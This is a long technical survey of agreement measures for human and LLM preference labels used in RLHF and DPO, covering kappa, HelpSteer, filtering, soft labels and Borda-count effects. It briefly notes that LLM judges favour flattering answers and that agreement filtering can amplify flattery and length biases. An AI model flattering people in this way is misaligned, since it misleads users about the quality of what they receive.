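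*PADMÉ* (2026) builds preference pairs for testing automated evaluators of AI agents. Three people labelled 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77 of them. Average pairwise agreement was therefore (77 + 73/3)/150, or 67.6%. The shortcut for randomised pairs converts this to 0.35, which matches the published Krippendorff's alpha of 0.350. Agreement varied widely between pairs of annotators, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.12 to 0.63.

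Krippendorff's alpha handles the widest range of data. It has the form

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between labels for the same item and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset, whatever their item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. It can be 0 or 1 for plain categories, or the squared difference for evenly spaced grades. An item with a single label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with, while other items contribute however many labels they have. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced data on these grounds, since annotators there contribute unequally and leave gaps.

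| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Graded scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses only items that both labelled | Counts only exact matches |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses only items that both labelled | Treats all mismatches alike |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two | Uses only items that both labelled | Allows evenly spaced grades |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Needs the same number of labels on every item | Treats all mismatches alike |
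| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Allows gaps | Allows unordered, ordered or evenly spaced labels |

On the 100 pairs above, Cohen's kappa is 0.490, Fleiss' kappa 0.488 and Krippendorff's alpha 0.491. For a balanced set of two-way choices, it rarely matters which of the three is used. Decisions about the data, such as whether to pool grades, can matter more. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for grades pooled across several aspects of an answer, and notes that this is higher than the average for the separate aspects. If answers tend to score high on one aspect and low on another, annotators' pooled grades will rise and fall together even if they disagree about which answer is better on either aspect.

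### Published figures for preference data

Three of the most quoted agreement figures come from one dataset at different stages of processing. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators graded individual responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. At least three people graded each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades were more than 2 points apart. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two.

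In the initial collection, the quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. The developers and their contractor then clarified the guidelines, had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed annotators who were untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with others. From each set of up to five annotations, they kept the three that agreed most. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points, and kappa reached 0.791. By then they had discarded about half of the annotations.

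Some of this rise may reflect better labelling, because clearer guidelines can settle edge cases and reviewers can catch careless work. But keeping the three annotations that agree most raises kappa whatever their quality. In the extreme case, if five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so a developer who kept the three most concordant labels would find perfect agreement among random labels. HelpSteer2's procedure creates a bias in the same direction, but a much milder one, since it uses five grades and most samples had only three annotations to begin with.

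Removing whole items has a similar effect. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), two annotators compared each of 720 pairs on a scale from −2 to 2. Dropping the 13% of pairs on which they differed by 3 or 4 points raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha on the dropped pairs was −0.69, because the researchers had selected those pairs for disagreement.

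In a later analysis of HelpSteer2, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used all the annotations for about 12,000 pairs, including those previously discarded, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This is even lower than the 0.465 from the initial collection, but the two figures may measure different things. Zhang and colleagues turned the grades into preferences by subtracting one response's grade from the other's, and they don't state whether the 0.389 refers to the grades or to these differences. Subtraction can lower agreement by combining the errors in both grades, or raise it by canceling out an annotator's tendency to grade everything harshly.

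The same analysis gives 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The annotators compared the responses directly and could mark a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. MultiPref's figure includes pairs on which people sharply disagreed, so the low figure doesn't show that its annotators were worse than those for HelpSteer2's final release.

The highest figure comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 filtered pairs, and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five annotators chose the better response in each pair and rated how much better it was, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The developers removed pairs if anyone had judged both responses invalid, kept the three annotations that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those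 three spanned more than 2 points. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering for the high agreement, but they give no kappa for the unfiltered labels, so readers can't tell how much the filtering contributed.

However, the filter alone guarantees a fairly high kappa. Three grades that span no more than 2 points have an average squared difference of at most 8/3, or 2.67. The final preferences have a standard deviation of 1.95, so the average squared difference between two preferences drawn at random would be about 7.6. Even if every pair had the widest disagreement allowed, kappa would be at least about 1 − 2.67/7.6, or 0.65. The actual kappa of 0.890 is well above 0.65, which is a more suitable baseline than zero.

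The spread of the preferences also affects comparisons of kappa within the dataset. The multilingual pairs have the lowest kappa, at 0.857, compared with 0.896 for the general ones. Annotators from a different contractor labelled the multilingual pairs and gave hedged judgements more often, so their preferences cluster nearer the middle of the scale. The published kappas and standard deviations imply an average squared gap between annotators of roughly 0.9 points in both groups, which means the multilingual annotators were about as close to each other as the general annotators were.

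| Dataset and stage | What annotators judged | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, initial collection | Helpfulness of one response | Early annotations | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, after improvements | Helpfulness of one response | Three most concordant, after quality checks | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, final | Helpfulness of one response | As above, without wide disagreements | 0.791 |
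| HelpSteer2, later analysis | Helpfulness, converted to preferences | All | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Which response is better, with ties | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Which response is better, and by how much | Filtered | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which response is better, and by how much | Three most concordant, without wide disagreements | 0.890 |

Every figure in the table is a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues preferred it to Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because, with so many annotators, the same few rarely labelled the same items. Although this is a good reason not to track individual annotators, it is a poor reason to avoid alpha, which doesn't require any two people to share a large set of items. The choice probably made little difference, since pooling 1,000 annotators gives both sides of each comparison nearly the same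 distribution of grades.

Agreement rates also depend on how researchers pick the items. Yan and colleagues compare the 70% agreement between their two human groups with 64% agreement between the experts and GPT-4. But the 64% comes from 85 pairs that staff had picked mainly because the human groups disagreed on them. GPT-4 might have matched the experts more often on the full set, so the comparison doesn't show that AI annotators are less reliable.

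### Early rates and a repeat of the labelling

The first well-known projects in this area published raw percentages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, which was trained partly on people's rankings of model outputs. Labellers who worked on the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a held-out group of labellers agreed 77.3% of the time. If ties were rare and chance agreement was 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The 72.6% rate is therefore almost the same level of agreement as a kappa of 0.465, though it can look more impressive.

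Agreement was lower for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, the source of HH-RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported agreeing with their annotators 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26 by the same conversion. Nobody can calculate agreement from the released dataset because each pair has only one label.

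In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online to relabel 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the dataset, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred until the reader moved a mouse over it, which let the researchers record what people read. Krippendorff's alpha among the new annotators was 0.25. Since they had to choose one response and the interface randomised the order, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 62%. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

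The new rates are close to the original 63%, even though the annotators and the interface were different. They are not far above the 50% expected from random choices. The rates may not hold for the whole dataset, because De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the conversations and reading through a moving window is less natural than ordinary reading.

### Items, annotators or the form of the question

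Dsouza and Kovatchev designed their study, presented at the 2025 CoMeDi workshop on disagreement in annotation, to find out where disagreement comes from. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's data, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course labelled them, with two people assigned to each pair. Each person did the task twice, once by grading every response separately from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two responses directly, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

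Developers often assume that comparisons give more reliable labels than separate grades. Here the two formats came out about equal:

| Measure | Separate grades | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, ties counted as a separate label | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one tie | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

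For the last three rows, the researchers derived a preference from the separate grades by checking which was higher. "No preference" makes up 20% of the labels in these data, so two people guessing at the observed rates would agree only about 36% of the time. With raw agreement of 59%, ordinary kappa is then about 0.36. The shortcut of doubling raw agreement and subtracting one would wrongly give 0.18.

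The same people labelled the same pairs in both formats, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could also measure how consistent each annotator was across formats. Annotators gave the same preference in both formats 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. On the full data, this is only slightly higher than the kappa between two different people answering the same question. They describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement between annotators, but this is true only after they remove the pairs with wide disagreements.

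The pairs that divided annotators in one format mostly didn't divide them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' answers were at least 3 points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical, and the size of the disagreement in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with its size in the other. When small language models replaced the annotators, the overlap with the human sets was below 0.07. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on task design and the choice of annotators than on the items.

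The evidence for the last part of that conclusion is weak, because two labels per item are a very noisy test of ambiguity. Two people can easily agree by chance on a pair that a larger group would disagree about. Suppose half of the items were ambiguous in both formats, and each of these had a one-in-four chance of producing a wide gap each time two people labelled it. About 13% of items would then show a wide gap in each format, close to the share observed for the direct comparisons, and the overlap would be only 0.25 even though the same items were ambiguous both times. If ambiguity in one format were unrelated to ambiguity in the other, the overlap would be roughly 0.11 to 0.15.

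The study also can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency, since nobody answered the same question twice in the same form. An annotator who changes their mind 40% of the time between a grade and a comparison might change it nearly as often between two comparisons. The drug-discovery project included five repeated questions to measure this kind of inconsistency. A study could estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each source if it repeated questions in both formats and had more than two annotators per pair.

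## What agreement shows about the labels, and how training can use it

Annotators may agree because they notice the same differences in quality, or because they share a preference for something else, such as length. Suppose two annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, and each independently picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Both pick the longer answer on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the shorter one on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If the order of the answers is randomised, their kappa is about 0.36, which is higher than the 0.25 that researchers found when they had part of Anthropic's dialogue data relabelled.

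If the developer discards every pair on which the annotators disagreed, the longer answer wins 64 of every 68 remaining pairs, or 94%. This filter strengthens the pattern and raises DPO's optimal margin between a long and a short answer from log 4 (1.39) to log 16 (2.77).

It is no accident that the margin doubles. If each annotator independently prefers the first response with probability σ(*m*), the odds that both choose it rather than both rejecting it are

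$$\frac{\sigma(m)^2}{\sigma(-m)^2} = e^{2m}$$

When *m* is a weighted sum of the leads in quality and length, the filter doubles both weights, so their ratio stays the same. In this ideal case, training on the agreed pairs with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as training on all the labels with β = 0.05. The filter makes the model follow the annotators' criteria more strongly without improving those criteria.

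Developers can check for a suspected length bias by recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second". In the example, chance agreement is then 68% and kappa falls to zero, so the shared preference for length explains all of the agreement. With real data, a large fall in kappa would show only that length and the labels are correlated, since longer responses may also be better.

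### Judges that agree with one another

LLM judges often agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset with labels from GPT-4. To check such labels, they had three PhD students and six language models compare two answers to each of 300 prompts. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs. The models agreed with one another on 90% to 96%, and with the students on 74% to 90%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

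Agreement between models and students is some evidence for this, but agreement among the models is much weaker evidence. If each model picked the better answer 96% of the time and their errors were unrelated, two models would agree on 92% of pairs. Less accurate models with similar biases could agree just as often. Each model scored every pair in both orders, which removes the effect of a shared preference for the first position but not of one for length or layout.

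Flattery is one such taste, since LLM judges in the rewriting experiments chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Judges who share this taste would often agree in preferring the flattering answer, so filtering for their agreement would make flattery a better predictor of the label.

### What annotators disagree about

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every label was a tie or a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

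The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes, then tested the list on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

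With samples this small, any of these shares could be off by ten points or more. Still, length and layout are among the most common spurious features and also among the things annotators disagree about most. Preference data may favour longer responses on average even though many people prefer shorter ones. Pairs in which someone chose the shorter response limit the weight DPO gives to length, and filtering for agreement removes many of them.

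Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error. The shares in the table are measurements, but they don't establish this conclusion, because the researchers inferred each cause from the text of the responses, and a difference in length doesn't prove that the annotators cared about it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when preference data can separate lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by a forced choice. An even split could mean that half the annotators always prefer the long answer and half the short one, or that nobody cares and everyone guesses. One forced choice per person gives the same data in both cases. If the annotators judged the pair again, those with fixed tastes would repeat their choices, and those who guessed would change theirs about half the time.

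Models trained on these labels don't reflect annotator disagreement well. One reward model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 grades, scored the preferred response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

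Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in reward could identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model that predicted both an average reward and how much people's opinions varied did modestly better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models.

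An LLM judge was no better at recognising divided pairs. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. A developer who replaced a panel of people with one such judge would therefore miss much of the disagreement.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Taste can't explain why the same person gives different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets with 100-point ratings. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers counted two ratings as inconsistent if one annotator scored closely similar items at least 15 points apart.

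By that test, 20% of 683 repeated ratings in PRISM were inconsistent. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their repeats, so a few consistent annotators probably supplied a large share of the 683.

The figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but it includes four pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in harm. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

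These inconsistencies are measured, whereas the explanation for them is a proposal. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference and answers anyway
- preferences constructed on the spot from whatever seems relevant
- artefacts of the task, such as confusion or careless reading
- genuine preferences

They classified 25 of 44 contradictions about identical PRISM content as non-attitudes. But their main criterion for a non-attitude was that the content, such as a greeting, gave no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all contradictions about generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from this criterion.

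More consistent annotators aren't necessarily more accurate either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the difference in ratings could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

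Consistency checks also miss annotators who reliably apply different criteria. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the other. Clearer instructions would address that disagreement better than removing either person. The study also used ratings of single items, and an annotator whose scores drift may still choose consistently between two responses shown together.

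### Errors with a common cause

Pooling many labels tends to cancel out careless mistakes, but not errors with a common cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could be one such cause. Annotators who work through distressing material for long periods might come to prefer responses that offer immediate validation. Some may see this material because they move between content moderation and preference labelling, and others because the preference data itself contains distressing prompts.

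Let *f* be the share of labels that people give under strain, and let δ be the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response. The pooled probability is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability without strain. If a fifth of labels come from strained annotators and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels from the same workforce wouldn't correct this. By the odds formula for DPO, a model that started from even odds would choose the validating response 77% of the time at β = 0.1.

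If annotators at the same company share schedules and workloads, their labels are also less independent than their number suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Agreement could still be high in such a workforce because people under the same strain would tend to make the same choice.

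These numbers are illustrative. There is evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements from people who label preferences. A company with complete records could test the hypothesis by checking whether the same annotators choose validating responses more often as their exposure to distressing material grows. If their choices stayed stable after adjusting for changes in topic and instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

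### Majority votes, filters and soft labels

When several people have labelled a pair, the developer must decide how to turn their votes into training data for DPO. A majority vote produces one ordinary label. A filter for unanimity discards any pair with a dissenting vote. A soft label uses the vote share *s* as the training target, so the optimal margin is log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the same as for a pair with many individual labels split in that proportion. For a three-to-one vote, this is log 3, or about 1.10. A hard label, like a unanimous set of labels, gives no finite optimal margin.

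| Votes | Majority vote | Unanimous pairs only | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | No finite target | No finite target | No finite target |
| 3 to 1 | No finite target | Pair removed | Target of 1.10 |
| 2 to 2 | Needs a rule for ties | Pair removed | Target of 0 |

Soft labels also change how much each pair updates the model. The weight on an update is *s* − σ(*m*), which at the start of training is 0.5 for a unanimous pair, 0.25 for a three-to-one pair and 0 for an even split. Once the margin on a three-to-one pair passes 1.10, the weight becomes negative and training lowers the margin.

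Treating each vote as a separate training pair is equivalent to training on the vote shares. For classifiers, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that sampling one vote per example in each pass through the data gives the same objective on average. Sampling does make the updates noisier.

Four votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would vote. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side. A vote of 4 to 0 then becomes 5 to 1, with a target of 1.61, and a vote of 3 to 1 becomes 4 to 2, with a target of 0.69.

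Soft labels preserve disagreement but don't remove a bias that everybody shares. If annotators independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the options compare as follows:

| How the developer uses the votes | How often the longer answer wins | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, or one vote per pair | 80% | 1.39 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 2.15 |
| Pairs on which two annotators agree | 94% | 2.77 |
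| Pairs on which three annotators agree | 98% | 4.16 |

Soft labels leave the bias at its original strength, while the other options increase it, but this benefit is limited when β is small. At β = 0.1, a target of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about a million, and the three-to-one target of 1.10 multiplies them by about 59,000. To keep a model's preferences close to the vote shares, a developer would also need a β near 1 or some other limit on how much training changes the odds.

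### Evidence on filtering

Before DPO was common, an early test used reward models. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from an existing collection of summary comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's range of agreement, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

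The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summariser, the model trained on mixed agreement levels also led to summaries that shared the most wording with the reference summaries. They suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

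The mixed set wasn't better in every respect, however. Gooding and Mansoor compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
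| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A developer who cares most about factual errors would prefer the high-agreement model. The held-out pairs were also a random sample, which favors training sets with a similar mix. The results are evidence against using only low-agreement pairs, and they show that maximum agreement isn't always best. However, they come from one task and don't involve DPO.

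More recent DPO experiments mostly report gains from filtering. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in several preference datasets. Removing the pairs where it disagreed with the label improved both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on almost all benchmarks. In UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels. Many of the others may be mistakes or near-ties, in which case removing them should help. But if the reward model and the original judge both favour lists, the filter will keep the pairs in which a list was preferred and discard some in which it wasn't, and benchmark scores alone can't rule this out.

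*Users as Annotators* (2025) filtered users instead of pairs, estimating how attentive each user was and keeping labels from the top 80%. DPO on the remaining data raised average reward by more than 10% and the win rate by about 5%. The users were simulated, and a reward model supplied the choices of a fully attentive user. The results suggest that a filter can remove inattention, but this design can't test how well the filter handles a bias that attentive people share.

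*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) built preference feedback from a model's own responses, keeping those that several automated evaluators scored confidently and similarly. The results varied between models. With a stronger Llama base model, the method improved a diagnostic preference score but not the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The filtering also made responses slightly less diverse, one of the drawbacks to expect from removing contested examples.

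Testing agreed and divided pairs separately would make such trade-offs easier to see. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct noisy labels, divides MultiPref for this purpose into unanimous pairs, divided pairs, and pairs that most often received a tie. A method could do well on the unanimous pairs by becoming more decisive on all pairs, which would show up in its results on the other two groups.

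### Evidence on soft labels and variable strength

Support for soft labels is strongest in ordinary classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority labels on three datasets covering images, politeness and logical relations between sentences. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy on all three and reduced the divergence between the classifiers' predictions and the spread of human answers by 32% on average. These classifiers predict opinions rather than write responses, so a small β can't turn their predicted shares into much more extreme behaviour.

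The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* provide a closer comparison because they use the same pairwise loss as DPO. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and another on every individual label, which is equivalent to using soft labels. On MultiPref, training on individual labels lowered the average probability for the preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The model's predictions became less confident overall, but it was no better at identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Its accuracy was about the same, at 64.8% compared with 66.3% for the majority-label model.

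A finite target on each training pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will predict disagreement on new prompts. The model also has to learn which features divide people. A single reward difference can't distinguish a pair people are indifferent about from one they strongly disagree about.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, change the loss without using vote shares. They treat β as a quantity that varies from one comparison to another and learn its distribution during training. With Δ for the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected one's, the loss for a pair is

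$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose the model strongly contradicts a label, with a Δ of −30. With a fixed β of 0.1, training pushes the model toward the label with a strength of about 0.095. Averaging over two equally likely values of β, 0.05 and 0.15, reduces this to about 0.047. Labels that the model strongly contradicts therefore have less influence, which helps if they are mistakes but may hurt if they express a minority's consistent preference.

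Imai and colleagues compared DPO with two versions of the method that differ in the shape of the distribution. They used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the trained models' responses against those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning only.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama, 1 billion | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
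| Community Alignment | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama, 1 billion | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama, 1 billion | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version matched or beat DPO throughout. The gamma version did better than DPO on PRISM but much worse on Anthropic's data, which contradicts the paper's general claim that modelling preference strength doesn't reduce overall performance.

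On PRISM, both versions also raised the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses across demographic groups. A larger gap may partly reflect a model that has moved further from its reference, so it isn't clear evidence that the model serves each group better. The method assumes that annotators differ in how strongly they respond to a common standard of quality, so it doesn't represent people who want opposite things, such as longer and shorter answers.

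### Pooled labels and the Borda count

When people do want opposite things, pooled labels don't tell DPO how much each group cares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a population made up of several types of user, each with its own rewards. They argue that a single model for everyone should maximise the average reward across users. With unlimited pooled data, DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response would win against an alternative drawn from the dataset:

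$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution from which the developer sampled responses to the prompt. The ranking is by implicit reward, so it determines which responses gain most relative to the reference model.

The result follows from the condition for a minimum. Assume a model flexible enough to give each response any implicit reward *r*. At the optimum, its predicted win rate for each response must equal that response's actual win rate in the data:

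$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side rises with *r*(*y*), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. If everyone had the same Bradley-Terry rewards, the Borda ranking would match those rewards whichever responses the developer sampled, but when there are different types of user, the ranking can depend on the sample.

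Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward | Borda count when 2% of samples are response 3 | Borda count when 4% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 50.05% | 50.20% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.14% | 50.18% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.33% | 45.43% |

Responses 1 and 2 make up equal shares of the other samples. Response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, so adding more of response 3 moves response 1 into first place. This reversal happens without any change in preferences, and more data wouldn't undo it.

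Responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied when the reversal happens, and at these sampling rates DPO would change the odds between them by only a few per cent. The effect is larger if the developer samples all three responses equally. At β = 0.1, DPO then roughly doubles the odds of response 1 against response 2, whereas maximising average reward would raise the odds of response 2 against response 1 about 150-fold, because type B cares so much about response 2.

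In a second example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1.00 for medium ones. But a medium summary beats either alternative in 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. The medium summaries it produces could look like a sensible compromise, even though few users strongly wanted one.

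Shirali and colleagues tested whether such differences arise with real opinions, using 5,101 answers to a survey question about buying an electric vehicle. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers. The Borda count ranked a moderately negative answer first, but the most negative answer had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed which answer had the highest Borda count. This is a calculation from a question they selected, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it affects DPO datasets.

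Soft labels don't solve this problem, because the Borda count already uses the full vote shares. A vote for response 2 counts the same whether the voter's reward for it is 1 point higher or 8 points higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover average rewards from anonymous comparisons alone.

Filtering for agreement can recover them, but only if the developer has a label from every type of user on every pair. With one annotator of type A and one of type B, whose reward differences are *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>, the odds among their unanimous choices are e<sup>*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub></sup>, and the log of those odds is twice the average reward difference. Drawing two annotators at random from the pooled population isn't enough, because both may belong to the same type. Filtering for their agreement only squares the pooled odds.

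This approach discards a large share of the data. In the three-response example, the two types would agree on fewer than 1% of comparisons between responses 1 and 2. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss function of this direct kind can use the remaining comparisons and still find the right policy. They also propose an approximate correction that needs only a second comparison labelled by the same person. Both approaches require datasets that record more about annotators than an anonymous vote.

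## Balancing the data across task types and response sources

DPO trains one set of parameters on every prompt in the dataset, so a habit that annotators prefer in one kind of task can carry over to others. Suppose a developer has 9,000 pairs from open conversation and 1,000 from mathematics, and exactly one response in every pair uses a list. Annotators pick the list in 70% of the conversation pairs but only 30% of the mathematics pairs, which makes 66% overall. If the model could learn only one preference about lists for all prompts, fitting that 66% at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds of writing a list by about 760. It would then write lists in mathematics too, where most annotators preferred prose. Balancing is meant to keep the larger task from determining how the model responds in the smaller one. If the two tasks counted equally, the overall rate would be 50% and training would not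 change the odds.

*When Data is the Algorithm* includes an extreme case of imbalance, a preference dataset made up entirely of coding pairs. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about as much in coding and lost almost nothing on science. The benchmarks don't show which habits carried over from coding to other tasks. Adding commentary could be one, because in some of the coding pairs the two programs do the same thing and the chosen response only adds commentary.

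### Equal counts, equal weights and adaptive weights

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the usual objective for DPO on *k* task datasets as

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i} \mathcal{L}(\theta, z)$$

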